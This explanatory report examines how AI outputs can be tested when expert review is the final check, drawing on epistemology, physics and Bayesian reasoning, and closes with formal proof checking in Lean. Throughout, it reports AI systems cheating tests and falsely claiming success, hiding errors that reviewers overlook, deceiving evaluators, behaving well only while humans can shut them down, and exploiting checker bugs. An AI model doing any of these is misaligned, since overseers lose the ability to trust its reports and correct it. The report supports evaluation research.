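# The ground-truth regress when experts are the final check on AI outputs

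## What a test of AI outputs needs, and how the regress starts

The ground-truth regress is a problem in testing AI systems. To find out how often a system is wrong, testers compare its outputs with a standard of correctness. On hard tasks, such as reading an ambiguous medical scan or judging whether a piece of research supports its conclusion, that standard is usually the verdict of human experts. But experts also make mistakes, and to find out how many, testers need a better standard. They can then question how good that standard is, and so on.

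The regress does no harm in much everyday testing, because a competent reviewer sees the mistakes that matter. It becomes serious when the concern is outputs that are wrong but look right, even to experts. A system would then pass a test that uses expert review as its standard, whether or not it was producing such outputs.

### Ground truth and gold labels

Ground truth is whether an output is right or wrong, regardless of what any reviewer thinks. Suppose an AI system reads a chest scan and reports no tumour. Whether the report is right depends only on whether the patient has a tumour. A test needs a written answer to compare outputs against, so testers record a verdict, called a gold label, and treat it as ground truth.

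For the scan, the gold label might be the majority verdict of three radiologists. If all three miss the same tumour, the ground truth is "tumour" but the gold label is "no tumour", so a system that finds the tumour is marked wrong and one that misses it is marked right. People in machine learning often say "ground truth" when they mean the gold label, which is harmless as long as the two match. This report keeps the terms separate because the problem it examines is that they can differ.

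Two numbers describe how good a reviewer is. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Both are necessary, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones. Testers can't calculate either rate from the reviewer's verdicts alone, because they must already know which outputs are flawed.

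### Why experts are the last check

Some tasks have better standards than opinion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

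A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether there is a bus in a picture, though nobody can write out exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about a narrower class that they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks: tasks without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers erred at random, averaging over many of them would remove most of the error, but on these tasks they tend to err in the same direction.

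Experts become the final check on such tasks more or less by elimination. The tasks are new, so they have no answer key. A proof checker can't be used because nobody has reduced "this experiment is relevant to that conclusion" to a specification that a machine could test. Waiting to see what happens may take years, or may be what the test is meant to avoid. Lay reviewers can't follow the material. That leaves the people who know the field best, and no higher authority can check their judgments.

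Some experiments use this arrangement on purpose. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model more able than they are, and experts then grade the result. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this kind of research on tasks that are hard for non-experts to supervise but easy for specialists, and they write that in these cases "Expert evaluation provides a ground truth". This report would call the experts' evaluation a gold label. Relying on it is reasonable when specialists do find the task easy. The difficulty comes when the task is hard for the specialists too and the experiment has no one more expert to check their grades.

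### Threat models, and outputs that look fine

Whether expert review is good enough depends on the threat model, which is an account of how an AI system could cause harm, including what the failure would look like to observers. Anyone who reads the transcript can see when a chatbot has insulted its user. But if the feared failure is a safety analysis that is convincing and wrong, the threat model implies that the people who read the analysis will approve it.

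Bowkis and colleagues describe a threat model of this second sort. They imagine developers who use AI agents to do a growing share of alignment research (the work of making sure AI systems do what people intend) and combine the results into an overall safety assessment of the next, more capable system. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents. They argue that even honest agents could produce research with errors that nobody catches, leading the developers to deploy a dangerous system that they sincerely believe is safe.

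Their main reason is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Human judges mark down the errors they notice, but they approve work with unnoticed errors as if it were correct. In an invented example, a system makes 100 errors, of which experts can see 80. Training removes 75 of the visible errors and none of the others. The system now makes only 25 errors, which is a real improvement, but experts can see just 5 of them. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 20%, although they are as good at finding errors as before. A catch rate therefore applies to a panel and a particular mix of errors, and it can become inaccurate when the mix changes.

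Expert review can also fail in other ways. AI systems may make what Bowkis and colleagues call alien mistakes, which are unlike the ones reviewers have learnt to look for. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it in a file named scheming_test.py, which lets the model under test tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check the file names. Agents also produce a lot of work, which pushes reviewers to hurry. Some future arguments might rest on concepts that no human can follow, in which case reviewers could not check them.

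This argument is a prediction, and the present evidence for it is partial. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on two models released in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks get harder to verify. The reported figures count only detected failures, so they can't confirm or refute that expectation.

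### A thousand outputs and twenty flags

In another invented example, a panel of experts reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI system and flags 20 as flawed. We assume for now that the panel never raises a false alarm, so all 20 are flawed. How many of the 1,000 outputs are flawed in total?

Perhaps there were 20 and the panel caught them all. Or perhaps there were 200, the panel caught one in ten, and 180 flawed outputs went through with expert approval. The panel's report is the same in both cases, down to the last digit. The general relation is:

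flag rate = (flawed share × catch rate) + (sound share × false-alarm rate)

With 20 flawed outputs, the right-hand side is (0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0), which is 0.02. With 200, it is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0), which is also 0.02. The testers observe only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns, since the sound share is one minus the flawed share, and one equation can't determine all three. Without the assumption about false alarms, the same 20 flags also fit a system with no flaws.

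| Flawed outputs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flawed outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 11% | 1% | 20 | 89 |
| 0 | does not apply | 2% | 20 | 0 |

If false alarms are impossible, 20 flags prove that at least 20 outputs were flawed. But the flags can't put an upper limit on the number of flawed outputs, which is what people want from a safety test.

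The testers could check the panel by having a more senior panel review the same 1,000 outputs. Suppose the senior panel flags 50, including the original 20. The testers treat the senior verdicts as gold labels and report that the first panel has a catch rate of 40%. That figure is correct if exactly 50 outputs are flawed. If 200 are flawed, the first panel's true catch rate is 10%, the senior panel's is 25%, and the reported rate is four times the true rate. The testers can't determine from the two sets of verdicts how many outputs are flawed. They now know that the first panel missed at least 30 flawed outputs, but to turn that into a catch rate they need the senior panel's catch rate. In practice, the regress starts here, because that rate is also unknown.

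Testers can partly get around this problem by counting how many flags two panels have in common. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 200 flawed outputs, and two panels of equal standing each catch a random tenth of them, independently of each other. Each panel flags 20, and on average they agree on 2. The testers multiply 20 by 20, divide by 2, and get 200, which is the right answer. If there were only 20 flawed outputs and both panels caught them all, the overlap would be 20 and the same calculation would give 20. Each panel flags 20 outputs in both cases, so the testers need the overlap to tell the cases apart. With three or more panels, statisticians can also estimate the false-alarm rates, again provided that the panels' mistakes are independent.

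The method fails when that proviso doesn't hold. Suppose that 20 of the 200 flawed outputs contain a familiar mistake that any expert spots, and the other 180 contain one that no expert spots. Both panels flag the same 20, so the calculation gives a total of 20, and the testers conclude with some confidence that the panels missed nothing. Their agreement is falsely reassuring because of correlated error, meaning a mistake that several reviewers or models tend to make on the same items.

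There are good reasons to expect different panels of experts to share errors. Experts in a field read the same textbooks, and Bowkis and colleagues list shared bias among human reviewers as one source of correlation that could spoil a safety assessment. They also cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A second panel of physicists in 1880 would mostly have agreed with the first that it existed. The training argument strengthens the concern for AI, because a system that has learnt to satisfy human judges in general will tend to keep the errors they generally overlook. Panels are therefore least likely to be independent on the errors that the threat model describes.

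### The same circle in philosophy and physics

Ancient philosophers already knew the structure of this problem. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports five "modes" by which ancient sceptics argued for suspending judgement. Three of the modes work together when someone offers a proof of a claim and the sceptic asks for a proof of that proof. If each proof needs another, the series never ends. If the proof depends on the claim it was meant to support, the reasoning is circular. If the speaker stops at an assumption, that assumption has no support. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the modern name, Agrippa's trilemma, and lists its three outcomes as an infinite regress, a circle or an ungrounded belief.

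Sextus is hardest on people who stop the regress by assuming something. He argues that an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right, and that if assuming something is a legitimate way to establish it, people might as well assume the conclusion and skip the argument. The same objection applies to testing. If testers can assume that the senior panel is right, they could instead assume that the AI system is right and not hire the panel.

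In the twentieth century the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived a close relative of this puzzle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* also traces back to Sextus. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains it with Descartes's example of sorting a pile of apples. Sorting good apples from bad requires a way to tell them apart, which everyone has. It is less clear that we have one for beliefs. To sort beliefs we need a good method, but to know that a method is good we have to see that it sorts correctly, which requires already knowing which beliefs are good. Chisholm divides the puzzle into two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?", and each seems to need an answer to the other first.

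Chisholm sees three positions. The sceptic concludes that neither question has an answer. The methodist starts from a criterion and uses it to judge particular cases. The particularist starts from plainly known cases, such as "this is a hand", and works out criteria from them. Chisholm favours particularism but admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his only positive argument, that we do know many things, just restates what the particularist assumes.

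Particularism is still a natural way to start testing AI systems. It corresponds to a known-answer test, in which the testers know the correct verdict on each item and hide it from the reviewers. The testers can use old problems that have since been settled, or plant flaws in sound outputs and count how many the reviewers find. It isn't clear how much such a test helps with flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

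Chisholm's lecture also helps show why the AI problem is more than general scepticism. He holds that we should trust our senses and memory unless something about the particular occasion gives us reason for doubt, such as seeming to remember having been drugged. An ordinary reviewer of ordinary work deserves the same trust. But if the threat model is that the system has been under pressure to produce convincing errors, we have that kind of reason for doubt. One can therefore reject ancient scepticism completely, as Chisholm does, and still be unsure about the thousand outputs.

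The nearest parallel comes from physics, where Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar that was supposed to vibrate as they passed. Feiten recounts in a set of seminar slides, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, that other physicists doubted the result, partly because so much radiation would have meant that the universe was burning itself up. Six other experiments failed to find the waves, but Weber found fault with all six, and his critics found fault with five.

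The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute from 1972 and drew from it what he called, in *Changing Order* (1985), the experimenter's regress. To learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. To learn whether the detector is good, they must see whether it gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether there are waves to detect. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a critic of Collins, puts the view in a sentence: a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Collins's page at Cardiff University explains why repeating the experiment doesn't help much. Experimenting is a skill, and there is no direct measure of whether someone has exercised a skill properly except that they get the right result, which in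 a controversy is the thing in dispute. (The physicists did try to break the circle by calibrating their bars, and Collins and Franklin disagree about what that achieved.)

The thousand outputs raise the same problem as the detector, with an expert panel in the detector's place. We would judge the panel by whether it flags the flawed outputs, but we need a good panel to identify those outputs. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, observe that Collins had revived the ancient debate about scepticism, apparently without anyone noticing.

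According to Feiten's summary of Collins's interviews, while the physicists were stuck they judged one another's experiments by the experimenter's reputation and personality, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Collins inferred that there were no scientific criteria. Feiten reasonably doubts this, since people may rely on reputation even when better evidence exists. But members of expert panels are also chosen more often for their qualifications and standing than for a measured catch rate.

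Weber's colleagues had one advantage over the testers of AI outputs. Their detectors gave conflicting results, so everyone could see that something was wrong. If all experts miss an AI system's errors, the panels agree and there is no controversy to start an inquiry.

### Where the regress might stop

People who think testing can survive the regress have proposed three ways to end it. A formal check mechanically tests an output against an explicit specification, for example with a proof checker or a software test suite, without relying on anyone's opinion of the output. In an outcome check, people act on the output and see what happens, and the result settles what the experts could not. In extrapolation, testers measure how the system and its reviewers do on tasks where experts can still tell right from wrong, and infer how both will do on tasks where experts can't.

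## The view that failures experts cannot see cannot be tested for

All three proposals answer an argument that testing is useless against errors that experts overlook. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system might produce flawed outputs that the best available experts approve.
2. Testers can count a system's flawed outputs only if they have a standard that separates flawed outputs from sound ones.
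3. On the hardest tasks, testers have no better standard than the experts' verdicts.
4. Testers will therefore record these flawed outputs as sound, and will get the same result whether the system produces many of them or none.
5. So no test can show whether the system produces them.

The argument doesn't show how often AI outputs fail in ways experts can't see, or whether they ever do. To judge the danger, people also need a premise about what to believe when testing can't help, and they disagree about that premise. Sceptics discount the threat model because they give little weight to any claim that no observation could count against. People who fear these failures take little comfort from a clean expert review, since it would have come out the same if the danger were present.

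### Why sceptics discount the danger

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) draw the sceptical conclusion about a more extreme threat, human extinction. They work at the AI company Mechanize, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. Their essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think the friendliness of today's chatbots is little evidence against this, because developers trained the chatbots repeatedly until they sounded friendly.

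Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, and one might even say that most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. But a plot is implausible without specific evidence for it. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable predictions about earlier ones.

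Their standard is more moderate than the title suggests. They agree that demanding an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want a theory with evidence behind it. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along. The investor Marc Andreessen was blunter two years earlier, when he called the views of people he considers AI doomers "non-scientific" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

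The cookie example works because poisoners are rare, and it would still work if the office routinely dismissed bakers whose cookies tasted odd. The staff would then learn little from tasting, since any poisoner still employed would be using a tasteless poison, but dismissing bakers doesn't create poisoners. In the same way, training on human approval can make a friendly manner poor evidence of good intentions without making bad intentions more likely, so someone who fears bad intentions needs a separate reason to expect them.

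The sceptical argument is weaker, though, against the threat model of Bowkis and colleagues, in which honest agents make mistakes, because ordinary error needs no motive. Everyone agrees that AI systems make mistakes, so the dispute is about how many of those mistakes get past reviewers.

### Why a clean review doesn't reassure the other side

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety. Engineers crash test cars and learn roughly what would happen in a real crash, and missing something usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why a good test result may mean less for AI.

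Karnofsky names the problem closest to our subject after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals lost their places for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career and concealed it unusually well. Suppose that developers change how they train a system and then find fewer cases of deception. The system may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving or learnt to deceive only when it won't get caught. Karnofsky concludes that honest behaviour in tests is "not clear comfort".

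His other reasons concern how test conditions differ from the case that matters. King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, and AI systems might likewise behave well only while humans can still modify them or shut them down. He sees no clear way to test how they would behave once humans lost that control. He also thought the systems of 2022 were mostly too weak to show the deception he wanted to study, though he expected this problem to be temporary. Finally, if systems become far more capable than us, safety methods that worked on earlier ones could fail without anyone noticing.

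Armstrong knew he was cheating, but John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that problems can also disappear from view without any intention to hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, fixing some problems but making the remaining ones harder to see. Engineers normally improve things by building them, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, and he argues that they can't do this with problems they can't see.

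One objection to the argument is that companies create incentives like the executive's all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that organisations do constantly hide problems, and that the public often learns of them only after a disaster. He thinks humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. That explains why hidden problems haven't killed everyone, but it doesn't show how many such problems remain after training on approval.

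Wentworth also imagines a medieval lord who doesn't know what to look for. The lord watches an enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. However long the two debate, he lacks the background to tell who is right. He could hire experts, but then he has to tell good experts from bad ones. Wentworth points out that people who know little about software can't pick out good software engineers, and he thinks the same is true of most fields. The regress therefore also arises a step earlier, when testers choose which experts to rely on.

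Part of Wentworth's case doesn't depend on hidden failures being likely. He expects developers to cope with problems they can see, so he advises people who want to prevent human extinction to work on the ones developers can't see. This is a reason to study hidden failures, but it doesn't show that they are common. Separately, he thinks one of the likelier ways for things to go wrong is that a developer will notice problems and train the AI in a way that only hides them.

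The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, had already noticed how easily this kind of reasoning supports both sides, and he compares it to sceptical theism in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good. They conclude that it probably serves none, and that God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "is" because they think human minds are too limited to see what reasons God might have.

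Nick Bostrom rejects a similar step in *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics had suggested keeping a new AI system in a closed simulation until it had behaved well in enough trials. Bostrom replied that a clever enough unfriendly system would behave well in the trials so that it would be let out. Danaher asks whether any amount of evidence would satisfy Bostrom and finds no obvious answer in the book. He is sympathetic to Bostrom, and thinks the comparison could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give another reason to share his fear.

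### How honest research could add up to a false assurance

Bostrom's system deceives its testers, but Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming deception. In their scenario, the overall safety assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it joins the workforce that assesses its successor.

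Besides sabotage, they set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe and the developers know it. They are concerned with the case in which the developers are sure the next agent is safe but are wrong.

The errors enter because researchers can't directly observe whether a powerful agent would do something terrible. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the agent. Humans make most of these judgements at first, but the agents make more of them later, and the humans come to resemble a funding body reading its grantees' reports. Even work that seems mechanical involves judgement from the start, since an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret what happens.

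Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make undetected errors, but they expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because of the training on approval described earlier. Alien mistakes can also be subtler than a revealing file name. Language models can sometimes recognise the author of a text from small clues, so a test written by an agent might contain clues that tell the model it is being tested, and no human reviewer would think to check for them. If agents invent their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that relies on it. The arguments that no human can follow might rest on rules of thumb drawn from more data than a person could read.

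Bowkis and colleagues also describe how an assessment can go wrong even when every piece of research in it is correct, within its stated uncertainty. They imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Taken as independent evidence, the papers suggest a low risk. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do, and nobody has noticed, the true risk is much higher than the assessment implies.

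To illustrate how much higher, suppose the next agent has a 20% probability of scheming before anyone reads the papers. A safe agent always gets a favourable paper, and a scheming agent gets a favourable paper half the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten favourable papers. After reading ten favourable papers, the developers should put the probability of scheming at about 1 in 4,100.

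Now suppose there is a 10% probability that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers come out favourable whether or not the agent is scheming. A scheming agent then gets ten favourable papers about 10% of the time, and the probability that the agent is scheming is about 2.5%, or 1 in 41. The developers have underestimated the risk by a factor of a hundred. Even a thousand papers based on the same theory would leave the probability above 2.4%.

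Developers might give AI-written papers less weight, which helps a little. If they assume that a scheming agent would get a favourable paper two thirds of the time rather than half, they calculate a probability of about 0.4%, still about a sixth of the right figure. This adjustment allows for each paper being weak, but not for all the papers being wrong together. To correct for shared error, developers need to know roughly what the papers share and how likely it is to be false.

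Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that developers will know which papers could fail together. The agents share training data and often weights (the numbers a model learns in training), reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods. A group of papers can depend on a common assumption even when no two of them look related. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't fails at once. Developers could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, leaving fewer connections to trace, but then they would have to trust the agent's choice.

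An expert who reads the ten papers one at a time could correctly approve every one. So even a carefully measured catch rate for individual papers wouldn't show how often the assessments built from those papers are wrong.

### What a clean review is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact value of a clean review:

probability of a flaw after a pass = (prior × pass rate of flawed outputs) ÷ (prior × pass rate of flawed outputs + (1 − prior) × pass rate of sound outputs)

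Suppose the probability of a flaw before the review, called the prior, is 10%, and experts pass 98% of sound outputs and 95% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they pass 882 of the 900 sound ones and 95 of the 100 flawed ones. The probability of a flaw in an output that passed is then 95 in 977, or about 9.7%, which is barely below the prior. If the experts instead pass only 30% of flawed outputs, 30 of the 912 that pass are flawed, and the probability falls to about 3.3%.

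The same calculation with other priors gives:

| Share of flawed outputs that experts pass | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 39.3% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 3.3% |

In the first row, experts pass flawed and sound outputs equally often, as in the five-step argument, so a clean review doesn't change the probability of a flaw. People who fear hidden failures are right that the review doesn't lower it, but it doesn't raise it either. A prior of 1% stays at 1%. The sceptic and the worrier can agree about the review and still disagree about the danger, because they started with different priors (the table's columns).

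Untestability is therefore a poor reason for either conclusion. A claim that cannot be tested keeps the probability it had before, which may be high or low. Sceptics can argue on other grounds that it is low, for example because the theory is vague enough to fit any outcome. Worriers can argue that it is high, for example from how often AI systems make errors on tasks where people can check the answers.

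Ben Garfinkel observes on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks worry more about the ones that are harder to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give such a risk a probability of around 10% on first hearing of it. If one in ten of these fears is justified, analysis would reduce nine of them to almost nothing and raise the tenth to near certainty, while a fear that nobody can analyse should stay at 10%. That fear would look more alarming than the nine only because nobody had learnt anything about it.

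Further reviews add little when experts catch few flaws. If experts pass 95% of flawed outputs and 98% of sound ones, it takes about 22 independent clean reviews to halve the odds of a flaw, and reviews by people with the same training aren't independent. A clean review can even make a flaw more likely. If a system's flawed outputs are more polished than its sound ones, and 99% of the flawed ones pass while the rate for sound ones stays at 98%, a clean review raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 10.1%. Experiments are needed to determine whether persuasive wrong answers fool reviewers in this way.

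Both sides therefore have a reason to want to know how often experts pass flawed outputs. A sceptic with a prior of 10% who learns that experts catch 95% of the flaws can reasonably stop worrying about most individual outputs, but the five-step argument implies that nobody can ever learn that rate.

### Some checks, or every possible check

The argument is weak at its last step, where it moves from errors that certain experts approve to the claim that no test can reveal them. Testers can investigate whether the errors evade particular experts with particular tools and a given amount of time. They can't investigate the much stronger claim that the errors evade every possible check, but a panel's failure to notice an error is hardly evidence for that claim.

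A failure that one kind of test misses can be caught by another, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel engines. The company programmed them to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. Karnofsky, who uses the case in his essay, guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and by working out how the device operated. He warns that these methods may not work for his King Lear problem, because nobody should give an AI system a real chance to disempower humanity in order to see what it does.

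The limited claim can be tested. If experts miss many errors because they lack time, tools or knowledge, then reviewers who have more of these should find errors in work that has already passed. In the earlier example, a panel flagged 20 of a thousand outputs. The testers could choose 50 of the remaining 980 at random and give each to specialists, who spend a week redoing the analysis. If the specialists find flaws in 5, the testers can estimate that about 98 of the 980 are flawed, and that the panel caught about 17% of the flaws that a week's work reveals. The sample is small, so the true number could easily lie anywhere between about 30 and 210, but the panel's own report couldn't provide even this rough estimate.

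If the specialists find nothing, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the outputs that passed contain a flaw this audit would catch. The result is stronger if the same specialists reliably find planted flaws of the feared kind. A clean audit is then evidence against the threat model, and its supporters should lower their estimate. They can still reply, perhaps correctly, that the remaining flaws take a month's work to find instead of a week's. But anyone who makes the same reply after every clean audit has moved to the claim about every possible check.

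A second prediction is that training on approval should reduce the errors experts can see by a larger percentage than it reduces total errors. In the earlier example of a system with 100 errors, training cut visible errors by 94% and the total by 75%. If training simply made the system better at its task, we would expect the two percentages to be roughly equal. Testers can compare them on tasks where they know the right answers. According to Wentworth, training on approval selects for what people overlook even in systems of low capability, so testers don't have to wait for superhuman systems.

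The claim about every possible check is also hard to fit into a threat model, which by definition ends in harm. People can usually observe harm sooner or later, even if they don't trace it to its cause. It would be strange to worry about an error that nobody could ever detect, even from the results of acting on it. But people can reasonably fear an error that evades every check available *before* the harm. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people. A test could have revealed the damage, but only by running for decades on a large scale.

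Most of the worried writers need only the limited claim. Wentworth's software executive could discover the silent failures by asking customers. Karnofsky recommends random audits, in which people make an extra effort to find the right answer, and research that looks inside AI systems for signs of deception. He would have no reason to recommend either if he thought no check could catch the errors. He comes closest to the stronger claim when he discusses systems far beyond human ability, but he is not confident either way. Bostrom may need the stronger claim, if Danaher has read him correctly.

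Barnett and colleagues' charge of unfalsifiability, by contrast, works only against opponents who hold the stronger claim. They say the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, and they name two: sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success instead of doing the task). Both are ways of winning approval for work that doesn't deserve it, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this tendency to get worse. This threat model therefore deserves a test by Barnett and colleagues' own standard.

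As evidence in the other direction, the sceptics say that OpenAI made its language models dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by deploying them, observing problems and patching them. This record is some evidence, since many of the problems were real and users would have noticed if they had persisted. But it includes only problems that people observed, so it is of little use in estimating how many they missed.

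Bowkis and colleagues write only that the research in their scenario "could survive extensive human checks", and they propose ways to test it. In one, a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The organisers know where the errors are, so they can record which kinds get through and which review methods work best. Another uses research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, so the testers have answers that the training data doesn't contain. In both tests, the errors may not resemble those an agent would make unprompted in new research, so the testers have to extrapolate.

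Only one part of their argument needs a further answer. They say that if an AI system defends its conclusion with concepts that no human can follow, the errors become "impossible to identify". That may be true for a human reader, however much time the reader has, but a machine might still be able to check the argument, provided that someone can state precisely what it is supposed to prove.

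## The reply that formal checks can end the regress

Mathematicians already use programs called proof assistants to check arguments that are too long or too strange for a human referee. A proof assistant has an exact language for writing theorems and proofs. One small part of it, the kernel, accepts a finished proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. AI companies mostly use a proof assistant called Lean.

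The case for stopping the regress at a kernel is strong. A confident tone can sway a second expert panel as it can the first, but it has no effect on a kernel, so training an AI system on human approval doesn't help it get a false proof accepted. The kernel also stays the same from one proof to the next, so people can examine one small program thoroughly instead of estimating a new catch rate for each panel and each mix of errors.

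Formal checks would also help with two difficulties that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In their scenario, ten papers depend on a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. In Lean, a proof fails unless every assumption it needs appears in the theorem or among the axioms. And if an AI system argues with concepts that no human can follow, Lean's kernel can still check the steps. People need to understand the concepts in the theorem, but they can ignore any that appear only in the proof.

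### From a claim to a checked proof

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use a simple example, the informal claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

Someone first has to translate this into a formal statement: for every real number x, if −1 ≤ x, then 0 ≤ x³ − x² − x + 1. Even here the translator has to choose whether x is a real number or a whole number, because the informal sentence doesn't specify.

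The proof starts by factoring the expression into (x − 1)² × (x + 1). The squared factor can't be negative, and x + 1 can't be negative when x is at least −1, so the product can't be negative. The author writes these steps as Lean commands, and Lean expands them into a complete proof. The kernel then checks the expanded proof and accepts or rejects it.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write a faulty argument in Lean. The argument factored an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The model found the right factors instead and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would know that the claim was true, but might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

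### What a pass guarantees

Testers who receive a proof from someone they don't trust can check it with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. The tester writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without a proof, and the solver supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. According to the documentation on Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a pass guarantees that the solver proved the theorem in the challenge file, used only axioms that the tester allowed, and produced a proof that the kernel accepts.

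Under the rule about axioms, a solver who added the theorem as an axiom would fail. This blocks the move that Sextus mocked, in which a speaker simply assumes the conclusion. The proof still rests on axioms, usually three, so in terms of Agrippa's trilemma the chain ends in an assumption. But the list of axioms is short and public, and the AI system can't add to it.

The guarantees also depend on conditions that have little to do with mathematics. The tester must trust the challenge file and the libraries it uses, and must have a working sandbox to isolate the solver's code. The tester also must not have compiled the solver's file beforehand, because that could have altered the challenge.

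The kernel must be correct too. If developers train a system to get proofs accepted, the training will reward exploiting any kernel bug the system finds, much as training on approval rewards errors that people overlook. Comparator can therefore run a second kernel, so that a false proof gets through only if both kernels are faulty. As with two expert panels, this works best if the two don't share mistakes, and separately written kernels probably share fewer than panels do.

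The tester learns much less from a rejection. The kernel rejects proofs of false theorems, but it also rejects a sound argument if the author has left out a step that any mathematician could fill in. It catches close to 100% of invalid proofs but raises many false alarms.

### Erdős problem 124

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, a problem by Paul Erdős that had been open for almost thirty years. Aristotle found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean.

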